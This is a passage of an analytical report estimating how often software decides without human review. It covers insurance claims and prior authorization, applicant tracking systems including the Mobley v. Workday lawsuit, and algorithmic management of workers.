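About a quarter of the rise came from clinics and hospitals changing how they sent their bills, and the rest from insurers processing more of both electronic and paper claims automatically. The two parts add up to 27 points, but the published rates rose by 31. The gap arises because weighting the 71% and 44% rates by the numbers of electronic and paper claims gives 64% for 2006 instead of the published 68%. AHIP may have averaged the insurers' answers differently for each figure.

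Pat Kennedy, a consultant who surveyed health plans every year, told Chin that 55% of claims were electronic in 2002 and about 68% in 2006. That is a rise of 13 points, compared with 31 points in AHIP's figures. If Kennedy was right, AHIP's sample may also exaggerate how quickly automation spread. AHIP had a reason to make its members look efficient, because insurers and doctors were publicly arguing over who was to blame for late payments.

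The remaining 21% of claims in 2011 involved some manual work, so a person reviewed at most that share. AHIP put the cost of processing a claim at $0.99 if software handled it and $1.36 on average, so the claims that involved manual work must have cost about $2.75 each. The extra $1.76 pays for a few minutes of a clerk's time, which is enough to correct a policy number but usually not to study a medical file.

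### What is known since 2011

The rates of 80% to 90% now quoted for health claims decided without a person come mostly from companies that sell claims software. These companies have an incentive to quote the customers with the highest rates, and a customer may count only the claims that reach the company's software.

Even if the vendors' figures are right, automation has grown slowly since 2011. The low end of their range, 80%, is one point above AHIP's figure for that year. At the high end, 90%, the human share would have fallen from 21% to 10% in about 15 years, a halving time of 14 years. If it had kept falling as fast as it did between 2009 and 2011, it would now be about 6%. Perhaps insurers ran out of claims that were easy to automate, or had better uses for their money. Automating every remaining claim in 2011 would have saved only 37 cents per claim on average.

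Two recent independent counts of insurance claims and denials don't show how many decisions software made alone. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, from the health research organization KFF, covers plans sold on the public insurance exchanges. Insurers there received about 451 million claims from clinics and hospitals in their networks in 2024 and denied 19% of them. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission, a state agency, counted 45.9 million claims that year, with a denial rate of 20.4%.

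We can calculate the minimum number of automated denials from the denial rate and the share of claims settled by software. Suppose an insurer pays 810 of 1,000 claims and denies 190. If software settled 80% of the claims, the minimum is zero, because all 800 could have been payments. If software settled 90%, at least 90 of those 900 claims must have been denials, because only 810 were paid. So if the vendors' 90% were true of the plans that KFF covers, software alone would have issued at least 47% of the denials, or about 41 million in one year. We therefore can't tell from a single auto-adjudication figure whether software denies many claims.

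Many of these denials are not final. If an insurer denies a claim and then pays it after the clinic corrects and resubmits it, the claim appears in the Massachusetts data as two unconnected claims. The 20.4% also counts both bills rejected for a missing code and refusals to cover an operation, although using software for the first is much less troubling.

### What insurers told the regulators about AI

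The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate, has surveyed four lines of insurance since 2021. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compares the results.

| | Motor | Home | Life | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 2021 | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Participating states | 9 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
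| Insurers | 193 | 194 | 161 | 93 |
| Using, planning or exploring AI | 88% | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| The same, for claims | 80% | 60% | no count | 54% |
| Older statistical models count as AI | no | no | yes | yes |

Each column covers a different line of business, and the NAIC has surveyed each line only once, so the fall and recovery across the fourth row do not show a change in AI use over time. The surveys also defined AI differently. The life and health surveys included generalized linear models, standard statistical formulas that insurers have long used to set prices, while the motor and home surveys left them out. The minimum size of the insurers also differed.

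The surveys classify models by how much of a decision they leave to people. A model "automates" if it acts without human intervention, "augments" if it suggests an answer to a person who decides, and "supports" if it only provides information. This report counts decisions at the first level as fully automated and those at the other two as partially automated.

In the motor survey, nine insurers used AI models to approve claims and none used them to deny claims. More insurers used models for steps short of that decision. Gaffney (2023), in *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*, reports that 96 motor insurers used them to inform adjusters, 58 to assign claims to staff and 55 to estimate losses from images. Fifty used them to determine the settlement amount, which can partly deny an approved claim. For example, an insurer that pays $600 on a driver's $2,000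 claim has approved the claim but refused most of the money.

Home insurers were more cautious with claims. Two used AI to determine settlement amounts, and a couple were researching how to use it to approve or deny claims. The most common uses were sorting incoming claims (triage) and finding cases where the insurer can recover its money from whoever caused the damage. More than 60% of the models for those two uses augmented human decisions, and more than 60% of the models that assessed images only supported human decisions.

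The same home insurers gave software much more power over who gets a policy than over claims. Ninety-one reported using AI in underwriting, the assessment of applicants, compared with 34 motor insurers. The main uses included verifying facts about the property and refusing applicants, though Gaffney combines automatic refusals with models that only contribute to a person's decision to refuse. About half of the underwriting models were automated. Insurers may automate underwriting more readily than claims partly because a refused applicant can try another insurer, while a policyholder with a claim has to deal with her current one.

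The life survey adds almost nothing on claims, because it lists claims approval among insurers' other uses of AI without giving the number of companies. Its totals also conflict. Cole and colleagues report that 94 life insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, but that 128 were doing so in marketing alone. The health survey has a smaller discrepancy. Cole and colleagues report that 78 of 93 insurers (84%) were using, planning or exploring AI, while the regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), gives 86 (92%).

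The category "using, planning or exploring" is also very broad, because exploring can mean research or a prototype. For the home survey, Gaffney reports 54% use in claims, compared with 60% in the table, and 42% use in fraud detection, compared with 55% in Cole and colleagues. The higher figures presumably include insurers whose models were not yet running.

No line of insurance has a second survey result to compare with the first. In 2026 the NAIC has instead been testing a questionnaire, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, with insurers in 12 states. It plans to revise the questionnaire and adopt it in the autumn, according to the minutes of its August meeting, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Cole and colleagues want a supplement on AI in insurers' annual statements, which would allow comparisons over time. Insurers would also have to report numbers of claims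 in it to show how the automated share is changing.

At the same meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, said that when he asks insurers how they control their AI, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He had heard this mostly in conversation and had seen little documentation. He suggested that an insurer should be able to produce an example in which a person challenged the software's result, changed it or stopped the process. He also said that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, were mostly still in early pilots at insurers. If so, agents can't yet have had much effect on the automated share of claims.

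### Lemonade's one third and one half

Lemonade, an American company that sells insurance through an app, is one of the few insurers that have published the share of their claims decided without a person. It reported in its 2020 stock market prospectus that its claims bot, AI Jim, handled about a third of claims from start to finish, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention".

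Lemonade automates more than 50% of claims and pays more than 50% instantly, according to Quartr's summary of a later investor presentation, *Lemonade (LMND) Investor presentation summary*. If both figures describe the same claims, most or all of the automated claims are paid. Like Upstart's "more than 90%", the automated share is too vague to calculate a halving time.

Lemonade has also contradicted its prospectus, which described a bot that declined claims on its own. In 2021 the company posted on social media that its software looked for signs of fraud in the videos customers record when they claim. After an outcry, it denied that it let AI reject claims automatically. Outsiders can't tell whether Lemonade changed its practice or only how it described it. The bot may have applied simple rules that Lemonade didn't regard as AI, such as refusing a claim smaller than the deductible (the first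 part of a loss, which the customer bears).

Lemonade's share also depends on what it sells. It began with insurance for tenants and homeowners, and a claim for a stolen bicycle is easier to settle from a phone than one for a collision between two cars. In its *LMND Shareholder Letter Q4 25*, Lemonade predicts that its car insurance will keep growing rapidly in 2026 and beyond. That growth could hold down the overall share of claims it handles without a person, as home equity lines held down the automated share at Upstart.

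### Permission before treatment

American health insurers make another large set of decisions before any claim exists. For many operations, scans and expensive drugs, the doctor must first ask the insurer to agree that the treatment is necessary, a process called prior authorization. A refusal can matter more than a denied claim because the patient may go without the treatment, in which case no claim appears in the data.

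The NAIC surveyed health insurers on whether they used AI in these reviews, and Humphreys gives the following counts. One insurer can appear in several rows, so the rows can't be added together.

| Type of plan | Insurers selling it | AI for approvals | AI for denials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | 76 | 52 | 9 |
| Small employer | 67 | 47 | 7 |
| Large employer | 66 | 45 | 5 |
| Student | 18 | 14 | 2 |

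These counts almost certainly include insurers that were only exploring AI. The full report, *2025 NAIC Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, states that 68% of companies selling individual plans, the same share as 52 of 76, were "currently using or exploring" AI to approve requests. Humphreys lists 29% as "in production" for prior authorization, the lowest of ten areas, compared with 62% for settling claims. He doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of companies or of models, but either way most of the reported activity in prior authorization was not yet in production.

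A system already in use may still leave the decision to a person. Insurers described tools that check whether medical records are complete or search them for relevant facts, and a nurse or doctor may then make the decision. Humphreys does not report how many of the prior authorization models were automated, and he suggests studying the level of decision-making in future work. In the survey, nearly six times as many insurers selling individual plans were using or exploring AI for approvals as for denials.

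Doctors and insurers handled only 40% of prior authorizations electronically in 2024, up from 31% in 2022 and 35% in 2023, according to an index from the insurance industry group CAQH (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). This series doesn't measure automated decisions, because a nurse may still read a request that a doctor sends electronically. But faxed forms are hard for software to process, and the electronic share of prior authorizations in 2024 was about the same as that of claims in 2002, just before auto-adjudication began to grow rapidly. If the pattern repeats, the automated share of prior authorization decisions could rise quickly in the next few years.

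CAQH also reports that nearly 60% of medical plans used AI in 2025 and that more than two-thirds used it for prior authorization and fraud detection. The second figure is larger than the first, so it must refer only to plans that use AI, which makes it roughly 40% of all plans.

In June 2025 AHIP announced that its member insurers had pledged to give at least 80% of electronic approvals in real time in 2027, provided that the doctor has sent all the necessary documents. This target is close to a measure of the automated share, because a real-time answer leaves no time for a person to read the file. If the electronic share of requests were still only 40%, and insurers approved electronic and other requests equally often, meeting the target would mean automating about 32% of all approvals. The target doesn't cover denials, and the insurers promised that medical professionals would continue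 to review requests refused on clinical grounds.

A 2024 federal rule required private Medicare plans, Medicaid programs and plans on the federal exchange to publish their first set of prior authorization figures, covering 2025, by the end of March 2026. They report the percentages of requests they approved, denied and approved after an appeal, and the average and median time they took to decide. They don't have to report whether software made the decision, but a median of a few seconds would mean that software decided at least half of the requests. A low average is less informative, and a median of "less than one day" could result from quick decisions by either software or nurses.

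### Laws that reserve denials for people

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or other software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, though software may still approve requests. The law probably changed less than its publicity suggested, because California already required a licensed professional to make such denials. Its main effect was to rule out the argument that software is exempt from the licensing requirement because it isn't a person.

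Other states followed with different wording. Since September 2025, Texas has prohibited reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Read literally, that also covers a recommendation that a doctor then adopts. Since the middle of 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and to use independent medical judgment. Arizona's rule comes closest to this report's definition of human review, but it doesn't set a minimum review time, so a doctor can still sign denials in batches, as plaintiffs allege happened at Cigna.

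On paper, these laws should keep the automated share of clinical denials at zero, but they cover a very small part of all denied claims. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *Health insurers denied one in five claims in 2024* (2026), strictly clinical reasons accounted for at most 1% of denials in the Massachusetts data, or about 94,000 of 9.4 million. That is 0.2% of all claims. If Massachusetts adopted California's rule, insurers could still deny the other 99% by software alone. The laws probably matter more for prior authorization, where medical necessity is the usual question. State insurance law also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover a large part of the American workforce.

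In 2025, the National Council of Insurance Legislators, an association of state lawmakers, considered a draft model act that would require a qualified human professional to decide on claim denials, whatever the reason. A model act has no force until a state passes it. In Massachusetts, such a rule would require people to review about 100 times as many denials as a rule that covered only denials for clinical reasons.

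Insurers could hire staff to do that, or they could pay small doubtful claims because reviewing them costs more than the claims are worth. They could also return incomplete claims to the clinic instead of denying them. That would reduce the recorded number of automatic denials, even though the same software would still be stopping the same bills.

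## How often does software reject job applicants before a person sees them?

Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure. The most popular claim, that software rejects 75% of résumés before a person sees them, seems to come from a company that sold help to job seekers and closed in 2013. The largest number comes from a lawsuit against the software company Workday, which told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its systems in about four and a half years. That total doesn't separate applications that a person read from those that nobody opened.

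### Four ways to go unread

Almost every employer with more than 1,000 employees uses an **applicant tracking system**, software for collecting, filtering, ranking and answering job applications, according to *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025), a University of Washington careers page for students. Some employers use the system for little more than storing applications, so its wide use doesn't mean that almost every large employer rejects people automatically.

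Suppose an employer advertises one job and receives 500 applications. The form asks whether the applicant may legally work in the country, and the system immediately rejects the 60 people who answer no. Recruiters call this type of question a knockout question.

The software then compares the other 440 applications with the job advertisement and scores each from 0 to 100. It rejects the 90 that score below 40. A simpler system might count keywords instead, with the same effect.

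The software then ranks the remaining 350, and a recruiter reads from the top. She stops after 100 applications because she has enough good candidates, so nobody opens the other 250. When she closes the vacancy some weeks later, the system marks those 250 "position filled" under her name.

The recruiter turns down 60 of the people whose applications she read and sends the other 40 an online test, which software scores. Twenty-five fail, and the system rejects them. Her colleagues interview the remaining 15 and hire one.

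| What happened | Applicants | Did a person open the application? | Likely record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disqualifying answer | 60 | no | rejected by a rule |
| Score below the threshold | 90 | no | rejected by a rule |
| Too low in the ranking | 250 | no | rejected by the recruiter, or no outcome |
| Turned down after reading | 60 | yes | rejected by the recruiter |
| Failed the automated test | 25 | yes, before the test | rejected by a rule |
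| Interviewed by people | 15 | yes | 14 rejected, 1 hired |

Nobody saw 400 of the 500 applications, or 80%. The system recorded only 175 rejections by software, or 35% of applicants. If the employer never enters an outcome for the 250 applicants at the bottom of the ranking, those 175 make up 70% of the 249 recorded rejections.

Under the definition used here, the fully automated share is 85%. It includes the 250 applicants whose applications went unread, because the software's ranking determined who they were, and the 25 who failed the test, because no person reviewed that result before it took effect. Counting the 250 is debatable. If the recruiter had read applications in order of arrival and stopped at 100, the rest would also have gone unread, but no software would have judged them. Employers left paper applications unread in the same way.

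The measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the next vacancy attracts 1,000 similar applicants, and the recruiter again opens 100 applications and sends 40 people the test. The share that nobody sees rises from 80% to 90%, but the share that the records attribute to software falls from 35% to 32.5%. An increase in applications can therefore reduce the share of applications that a person sees, even if nobody changes the software's settings.

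### Where the 75% came from

Assaf, a human resources consultant, heard a speaker repeat the claim that tracking systems reject 75% of applications and "a human never sees them". In *Your Job Application Was Rejected by a Human, Not a Computer* (2020), she traced it to Preptel, a job-search company that went out of business in August 2013. The figure seems to have had no study or survey behind it, according to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants—People Are*, which recounts her search.

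Fortune's 2014 advice column *How to keep your resume from getting lost in cyberspace* told a reader that the number "probably" came from a Preptel study, but no such study seems to have turned up. *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth*, from the career-advice website The Interview Guys, traces the claim to a 2012 sales pitch and states that Preptel never published a method.

Preptel sold help with getting past tracking systems, so it had a reason to make them sound frightening. The people correcting the claim also have a stake in it. HiringThing sells a tracking system and would prefer applicants to blame recruiters rather than the software.

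Even without evidence, the 75% figure could be close to the truth for some employers. In the invented pool of 500, it would be roughly right to say that a person never sees 75% of applications, but badly wrong to say that software rejects that many. The popular version combines these claims, so evidence against automatic rejection is often taken as evidence that people read most applications. But most applications could go unread even if no employer ever rejected anyone automatically.

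### Two surveys that both found 92%

The best-known recent attempt to test the claim that software rejects most job applicants comes from Enhancv, a company that sells a résumé builder. It interviewed 25 American recruiters and human resources staff, and 92% said their systems do not automatically reject résumés for their formatting or content, according to BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants*. *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth* (Williams, 2025) reports that the recruiters worked in fields such as technology, healthcare, finance and retail, and together used more than ten tracking systems.

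The 92% is 23 of Enhancv's 25 recruiters. Even if Enhancv had picked them at random, the share of all recruiters whose systems do reject on content could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. The wording matters as much as the sample. A recruiter whose system rejects everyone without a work permit could truthfully answer that it doesn't reject on formatting or content, because the permit question is neither. The recruiters said the real reasons many candidates don't advance are the number of applications and the time of submission, which is consistent with employers reading the early applications and never reaching the late ones.

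A much larger survey seems to show the opposite. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed about 2,250 executives in the US, Britain and Germany. Of these, 92% used a tracking or recruitment system to "filter or rank" applicants for high-skilled jobs at the first stage, and 94% did so for jobs that need some training but not a degree.

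The two results are compatible because "filter or rank" covers both an employer that rejects everyone below a threshold and one whose recruiter reads the whole list in the software's suggested order. An executive at the second employer would be among the 92% in *Hidden Workers*, and a recruiter there could be among Enhancv's 92%.

Fuller and colleagues also found that 88% of employers agreed that the process screens out qualified, high-skilled candidates because they don't match the exact criteria in the job description. About half of employers filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history. These answers are good evidence that rigid criteria lead employers to reject some suitable people. They don't show how many, because an executive could agree with the statement whether they knew of one such case in a thousand or three hundred.

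The report's most quoted number, 27 million, counts Americans who want work or more hours, whether or not any software has rejected them. Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021) describes them as people who would gladly fill vacancies, and whose applications usually go "straight to the rejection pile".

More recent surveys tend to be even broader. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* cites a report from HireVue, which sells automated interviews and tests, that found about 70% of companies used AI in human resources and recruitment. That would include a company that only uses a chatbot to draft its job advertisements.

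| Source | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result | Commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preptel, by 2012 | no known sample | applications that software rejects unseen | 75% | sold help to job seekers |
| *Hidden Workers*, 2021 | about 2,250 executives | employers that filter or rank high-skilled applicants by software | 92% | Accenture advises employers |
| Enhancv, 2025 | 25 recruiters | recruiters whose system doesn't reject on formatting or content | 92% | sells a résumé builder |
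| HireVue | companies | companies that use AI in human resources or recruitment | about 70% | sells automated interviews |

Preptel's figure is the only one that gives a share of applications, and the only one with no known evidence behind it. The others count employers or recruiters, not decisions. The systems used by the two exceptions among Enhancv's 25 recruiters could reject more people than the other 23 recruiters combined.

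### What Workday has told a court

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was turned down for all of them. His surviving claims concern disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally.

Early in the case, the evidence of automation was mostly the timing of rejections. Mobley alleged that he applied for a job at the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024). Judge Rita Lin reasoned that the number and timing of his rejections supported a "plausible inference" that software was rejecting him automatically, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley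 v. Workday, Inc* recounts. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. See and Tyman (2024) note in *Mobley v. Workday* that the parties still had to test the cause of the rejection in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after the application, probably comes from software, but the software could be applying a knockout question that Unum wrote, with no AI involved. Four other applicants joined Mobley's lawsuit in 2025. The five said they had submitted more than 3,000 applications in total and that some were rejected within minutes, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit*. Nobody has published how many were rejected that quickly, and people who suspect automation tend to remember the fastest rejections.

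A slow rejection doesn't show that a person reviewed the application either. An employer can set the system to reject an applicant immediately but send the email a week later, to make the decision seem carefully considered.

### The 1.1 billion rejections

In early 2025 Mobley asked to notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. Workday gave the court the figure of 1.1 billion rejections when it objected that the group would be far too large. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes the figure and calls it a "rough estimate". The period it covers began on 24 September 2020, so it comes to roughly 250 million rejections a year.

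The number includes every rejection made through Workday's platform, whether by a person or by software. It counts, for example, a candidate whom a recruiter interviewed twice before choosing someone else. Workday also had a reason to prefer a high estimate, because it was arguing that notifying so many people would be unmanageable. The figure could be used as the total when calculating the share of rejections that software made before a person saw the application, but nobody has supplied a count of those rejections.

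Workday says its AI can't reject an applicant without some participation by the employer, but it had advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward" on its website. "Dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for recording an outcome. Both statements could be accurate if an employer sets a rule once and the software then applies it to every applicant, because the employer would have participated without anyone reviewing the individual cases.

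Judge Lin granted Mobley's request in May 2025. She defined the group as applicants whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended, if either the employer received the result or the system rejected them automatically. A "low" rating from Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting, could be enough to include an applicant.

That definition is both broader and narrower than fully automated rejection. It includes applicants who received a low rating but whose résumés a recruiter then read carefully, although experiments suggest that recruiters often follow such ratings. It excludes people the system rejected solely on criteria the employer chose, such as a required license, because the judge considered Workday no different from a spreadsheet in those cases. Most knockout rejections would fall outside the group, even though they are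 the clearest examples of fully automated hiring decisions. A complete list of the group's members would therefore not show how many applicants were rejected automatically.

The number of people who joined the lawsuit is an even weaker measure of how many applicants software rejected before a person saw them, because it reflects publicity and persistence at least as much as software. To join, applicants had to hear about the case and submit a form by 7 March 2026, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a notice from the plaintiffs' lawyers. More than 15,000 did, a figure confirmed in a court order of 7 October, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

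In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes, which would also cover race, sex and disability. They again pointed to timing, arguing that quick rejections in the evening, overnight and at weekends suggest automation, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. They also presented a disparity of more than 18 standard deviations in rejections of Black applicants. That figure measures how unlikely the disparity is to be due to chance, and for a gap of a given size it grows with the number of applicants. With a million people in each group and rejection rates near 50%, a gap of about 1.3 percentage points would reach 18 standard deviations. The disparity doesn't show whether people or software made the rejections.

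In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the new classes and asked the judge to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. It adds that most of its customers never used Candidate Skills Match, as Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports.

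The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had switched on at least one of the disputed AI features and nearly 500 that had not, so roughly 18% of those employers had. If they were typical and all rejected the same number of people, the features could have scored at most about 200 million of the 1.1 billion rejected applications. Both assumptions may be wrong, because large employers receive more applications and have more reason to filter them. The 18% also comes from one side of a lawsuit and leaves out knockout questions.

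Workday draws a different conclusion from the comparison, pointing out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because nearly every employer rejects or ignores most of its applicants. Comparing rejection rates and the time to rejection would be much more informative.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet determined how many applicants Workday's software rejected, and it may never need to.

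### What regulators have asked employers to publish

New York City has come closest to requiring public data on hiring software. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, to publish a summary of the audit and to notify candidates. The summary gives the share of applicants the tool selects, or the share it scores above the median, by sex and by race or ethnicity. It also gives the impact ratio, which is each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.8.

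Those selection rates would be a useful start, because a tool that selects 10% of applicants leaves people much less to decide than one that selects 90%. But the summaries don't have to state whether a person looked at the applicants the tool didn't select, and an employer may in some cases rely on an audit of other employers' data.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. An employer can decide that its recruiters have enough discretion to exempt its tool, and outsiders can't distinguish that employer from one that uses no tool or one that ignores the law.

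The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a New York State audit from December 2025 found serious weaknesses in how it enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Mills (2026) also criticizes the city's enforcement in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

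Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, audited companies that make and supply hiring software. In its November 2024 report, it made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The regulator described what the tools could do but didn't publish how many people any of them had rejected.

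California's employment discrimination rules have required employers since October 2025 to keep the data from automated decision systems for at least four years. The rules cover even software that only helps a person decide, so the retained records should include many partially automated decisions too. From January 2027, the state's privacy rules will also require larger businesses to tell applicants about technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To stay outside that category, an employer needs a reviewer who understands the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

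This is close to the definition of human review used here, but it gives employers a reason to list a reviewer in the record even if that person has no time to read anything. Neither set of rules requires employers to publish how many applicants they reject automatically. The four-year retention rule may be more useful, because it could preserve the data for a court or regulator to count those rejections later.

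### The records that would make a series

Nobody seems to publish counts of automatic rejections over time, for any country or even for one large employer. The underlying records probably exist, because applicant tracking systems typically log each change in an application's status. To count automatic rejections, an analyst would need to know when each change happened, which user or rule caused it, and whether anyone had opened the application beforehand. An example with four invented applicants shows why all three are needed.

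| Applied | Rejected in the system | Email sent | Caused by | Opened before rejection? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 March, 21:10 | 2 March, 21:10 | 2 March, 21:11 | rule: no work permit | no |
| 2 March, 23:40 | 2 March, 23:41 | 9 March, 09:00 | rule: score below 40 | no |
| 3 March, 08:15 | 20 April, 16:02 | 20 April, 16:02 | recruiter, with 249 others | no |
| 3 March, 08:30 | 5 March, 11:20 | 5 March, 11:20 | recruiter | yes, for four minutes |

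Only the first rejection looks automatic from the emails, but the second does too once you read the column that names the cause. The third applicant's record names a recruiter, but she rejected 250 people in the same minute without opening their applications. Only the fourth applicant may have had human review, though having the application open on a screen for four minutes doesn't establish that anyone read it.

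With these records, the analyst could group applications by the month they arrived, as with insurance claims, and calculate the automated share for each month. The same employers would have to report every month. Rejections based on knockout questions would have to be counted separately, because few people object to software that rejects an applicant for a surgeon's job who has no medical license.

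Vendors could produce such figures more easily than employers. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, though not all of them for hiring. Workday acknowledged in court that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, if a customer consents, which rating an applicant received. Its contracts prohibit it from viewing applicants' personal data without a court order, but monthly totals by cause wouldn't need to identify anyone.

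Vendors are also starting to advertise more detailed records. In October, Workday (2026) announced AI agents that work in the background on hiring, payroll and accounting. Customers choose which actions the agents may take alone, and the system logs each action, the information the agent used and who approved it. An employer that keeps those logs could calculate the share of decisions made without human review from the day it starts using an agent, but it would have no comparable figure for earlier years.

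## How far do algorithms manage workers, and who checks their decisions?

**Algorithmic management** is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. The software may, for example, plan their shifts, time their work and warn them when they fall behind. A survey cited by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) found that algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers in 2024. This is a share of workers rather than decisions, and no survey seems to have measured how many management decisions take effect without human review. The most detailed evidence of unreviewed decisions comes from a legal case about Uber drivers.

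### From the next task to the last day

A manager's job has several functions, and software can take over each one separately. The table gives a typical example of each.

| Function | Warehouse or office | Delivery or ride-hailing platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assigning tasks | a handheld scanner sends a picker to the next shelf | the app offers a trip to a nearby driver |
| Setting schedules | software drafts the rota from expected orders | the app opens the best shifts to some couriers first |
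| Setting pay | software works out a bonus from items packed | the app sets the price of each trip |
| Monitoring | a computer logs when a clerk starts and stops work | the phone reports a courier's location |
| Rating | software ranks call-centre staff by length of call | the app averages customers' stars |
| Disciplining | software sends a warning to a packer below target | the app suspends a driver for a suspicious detour |
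| Dismissing | software lists the lowest performers, and a manager dismisses them | the app permanently closes a low-rated driver's account |

Monitoring and rating are forms of detection, and they lead to a decision only when they have consequences for the worker. In a warehouse or office, a supervisor can usually step in before that happens. EPRS finds that most current systems assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. But a courier who works through a platform may never deal with a manager.

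One system can also combine several functions. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalized couriers who missed work, even through illness or a strike, by cutting their access to later shifts. The software monitored attendance, rated couriers on it and set their schedules accordingly, so no manager had to single out a courier to penalize.

Calculating one automated share for all these functions makes little sense. Suppose 1,000 drivers each receive 20 trip offers a day for 300 days, and the platform closes 50 accounts in that time. Software makes all six million offers. The automated share of all decisions is above 99.999% if a person carefully reviews every closure and 100% if nobody reviews any. The automated share of the 50 closures is the figure that matters to a driver.

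### What the surveys asked

In a survey published in 2025, the OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool. Four give instructions, for example by allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor workers, tracking things such as working time, location, fatigue or the tone of phone calls. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping a leaderboard, rewarding good work or sanctioning poor work.

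In the US, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one of these tools, and more than three-quarters said it had ten or more. The share with at least one averaged 79% across the four European countries and was 40% in Japan. European firms used tools for instruction (69%) and monitoring (67%) about twice as often as tools for evaluation (35%).

Software for sanctioning poor performance was one of the less common tools. Across the six countries, 14% of firms used it, compared with 23% that used software to reward good performance. American firms probably account for much of the 14%. If the average gives each country equal weight and 60% of US firms had such a tool, the average for the other five countries would be about 5%.

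All these figures measure use of a tool, and a firm counts as a user whether the software decides or only advises. Managers who use the tools mostly told the OECD that their own decisions had improved, and they credited better information, more speed and more autonomy, which suggests that many of them still make the decisions. But 27% reported that people couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A manager who can't follow the logic of a recommendation lacks some of the information needed to review it.

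Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, an ethics officer, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. None of these involves reviewing an individual decision before it takes effect, though a complaint may lead to a review afterwards.

EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, also surveys employers, and in 2024 only 14.5% of firms in its survey used algorithmic management, according to EPRS. The 42.3% comes from workers, in the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working life. National figures ranged from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark. These figures measure how many workers feel software's influence, but a Danish nurse whose manager checks every computer-made rota could count the same as a courier whose app makes the final decision.

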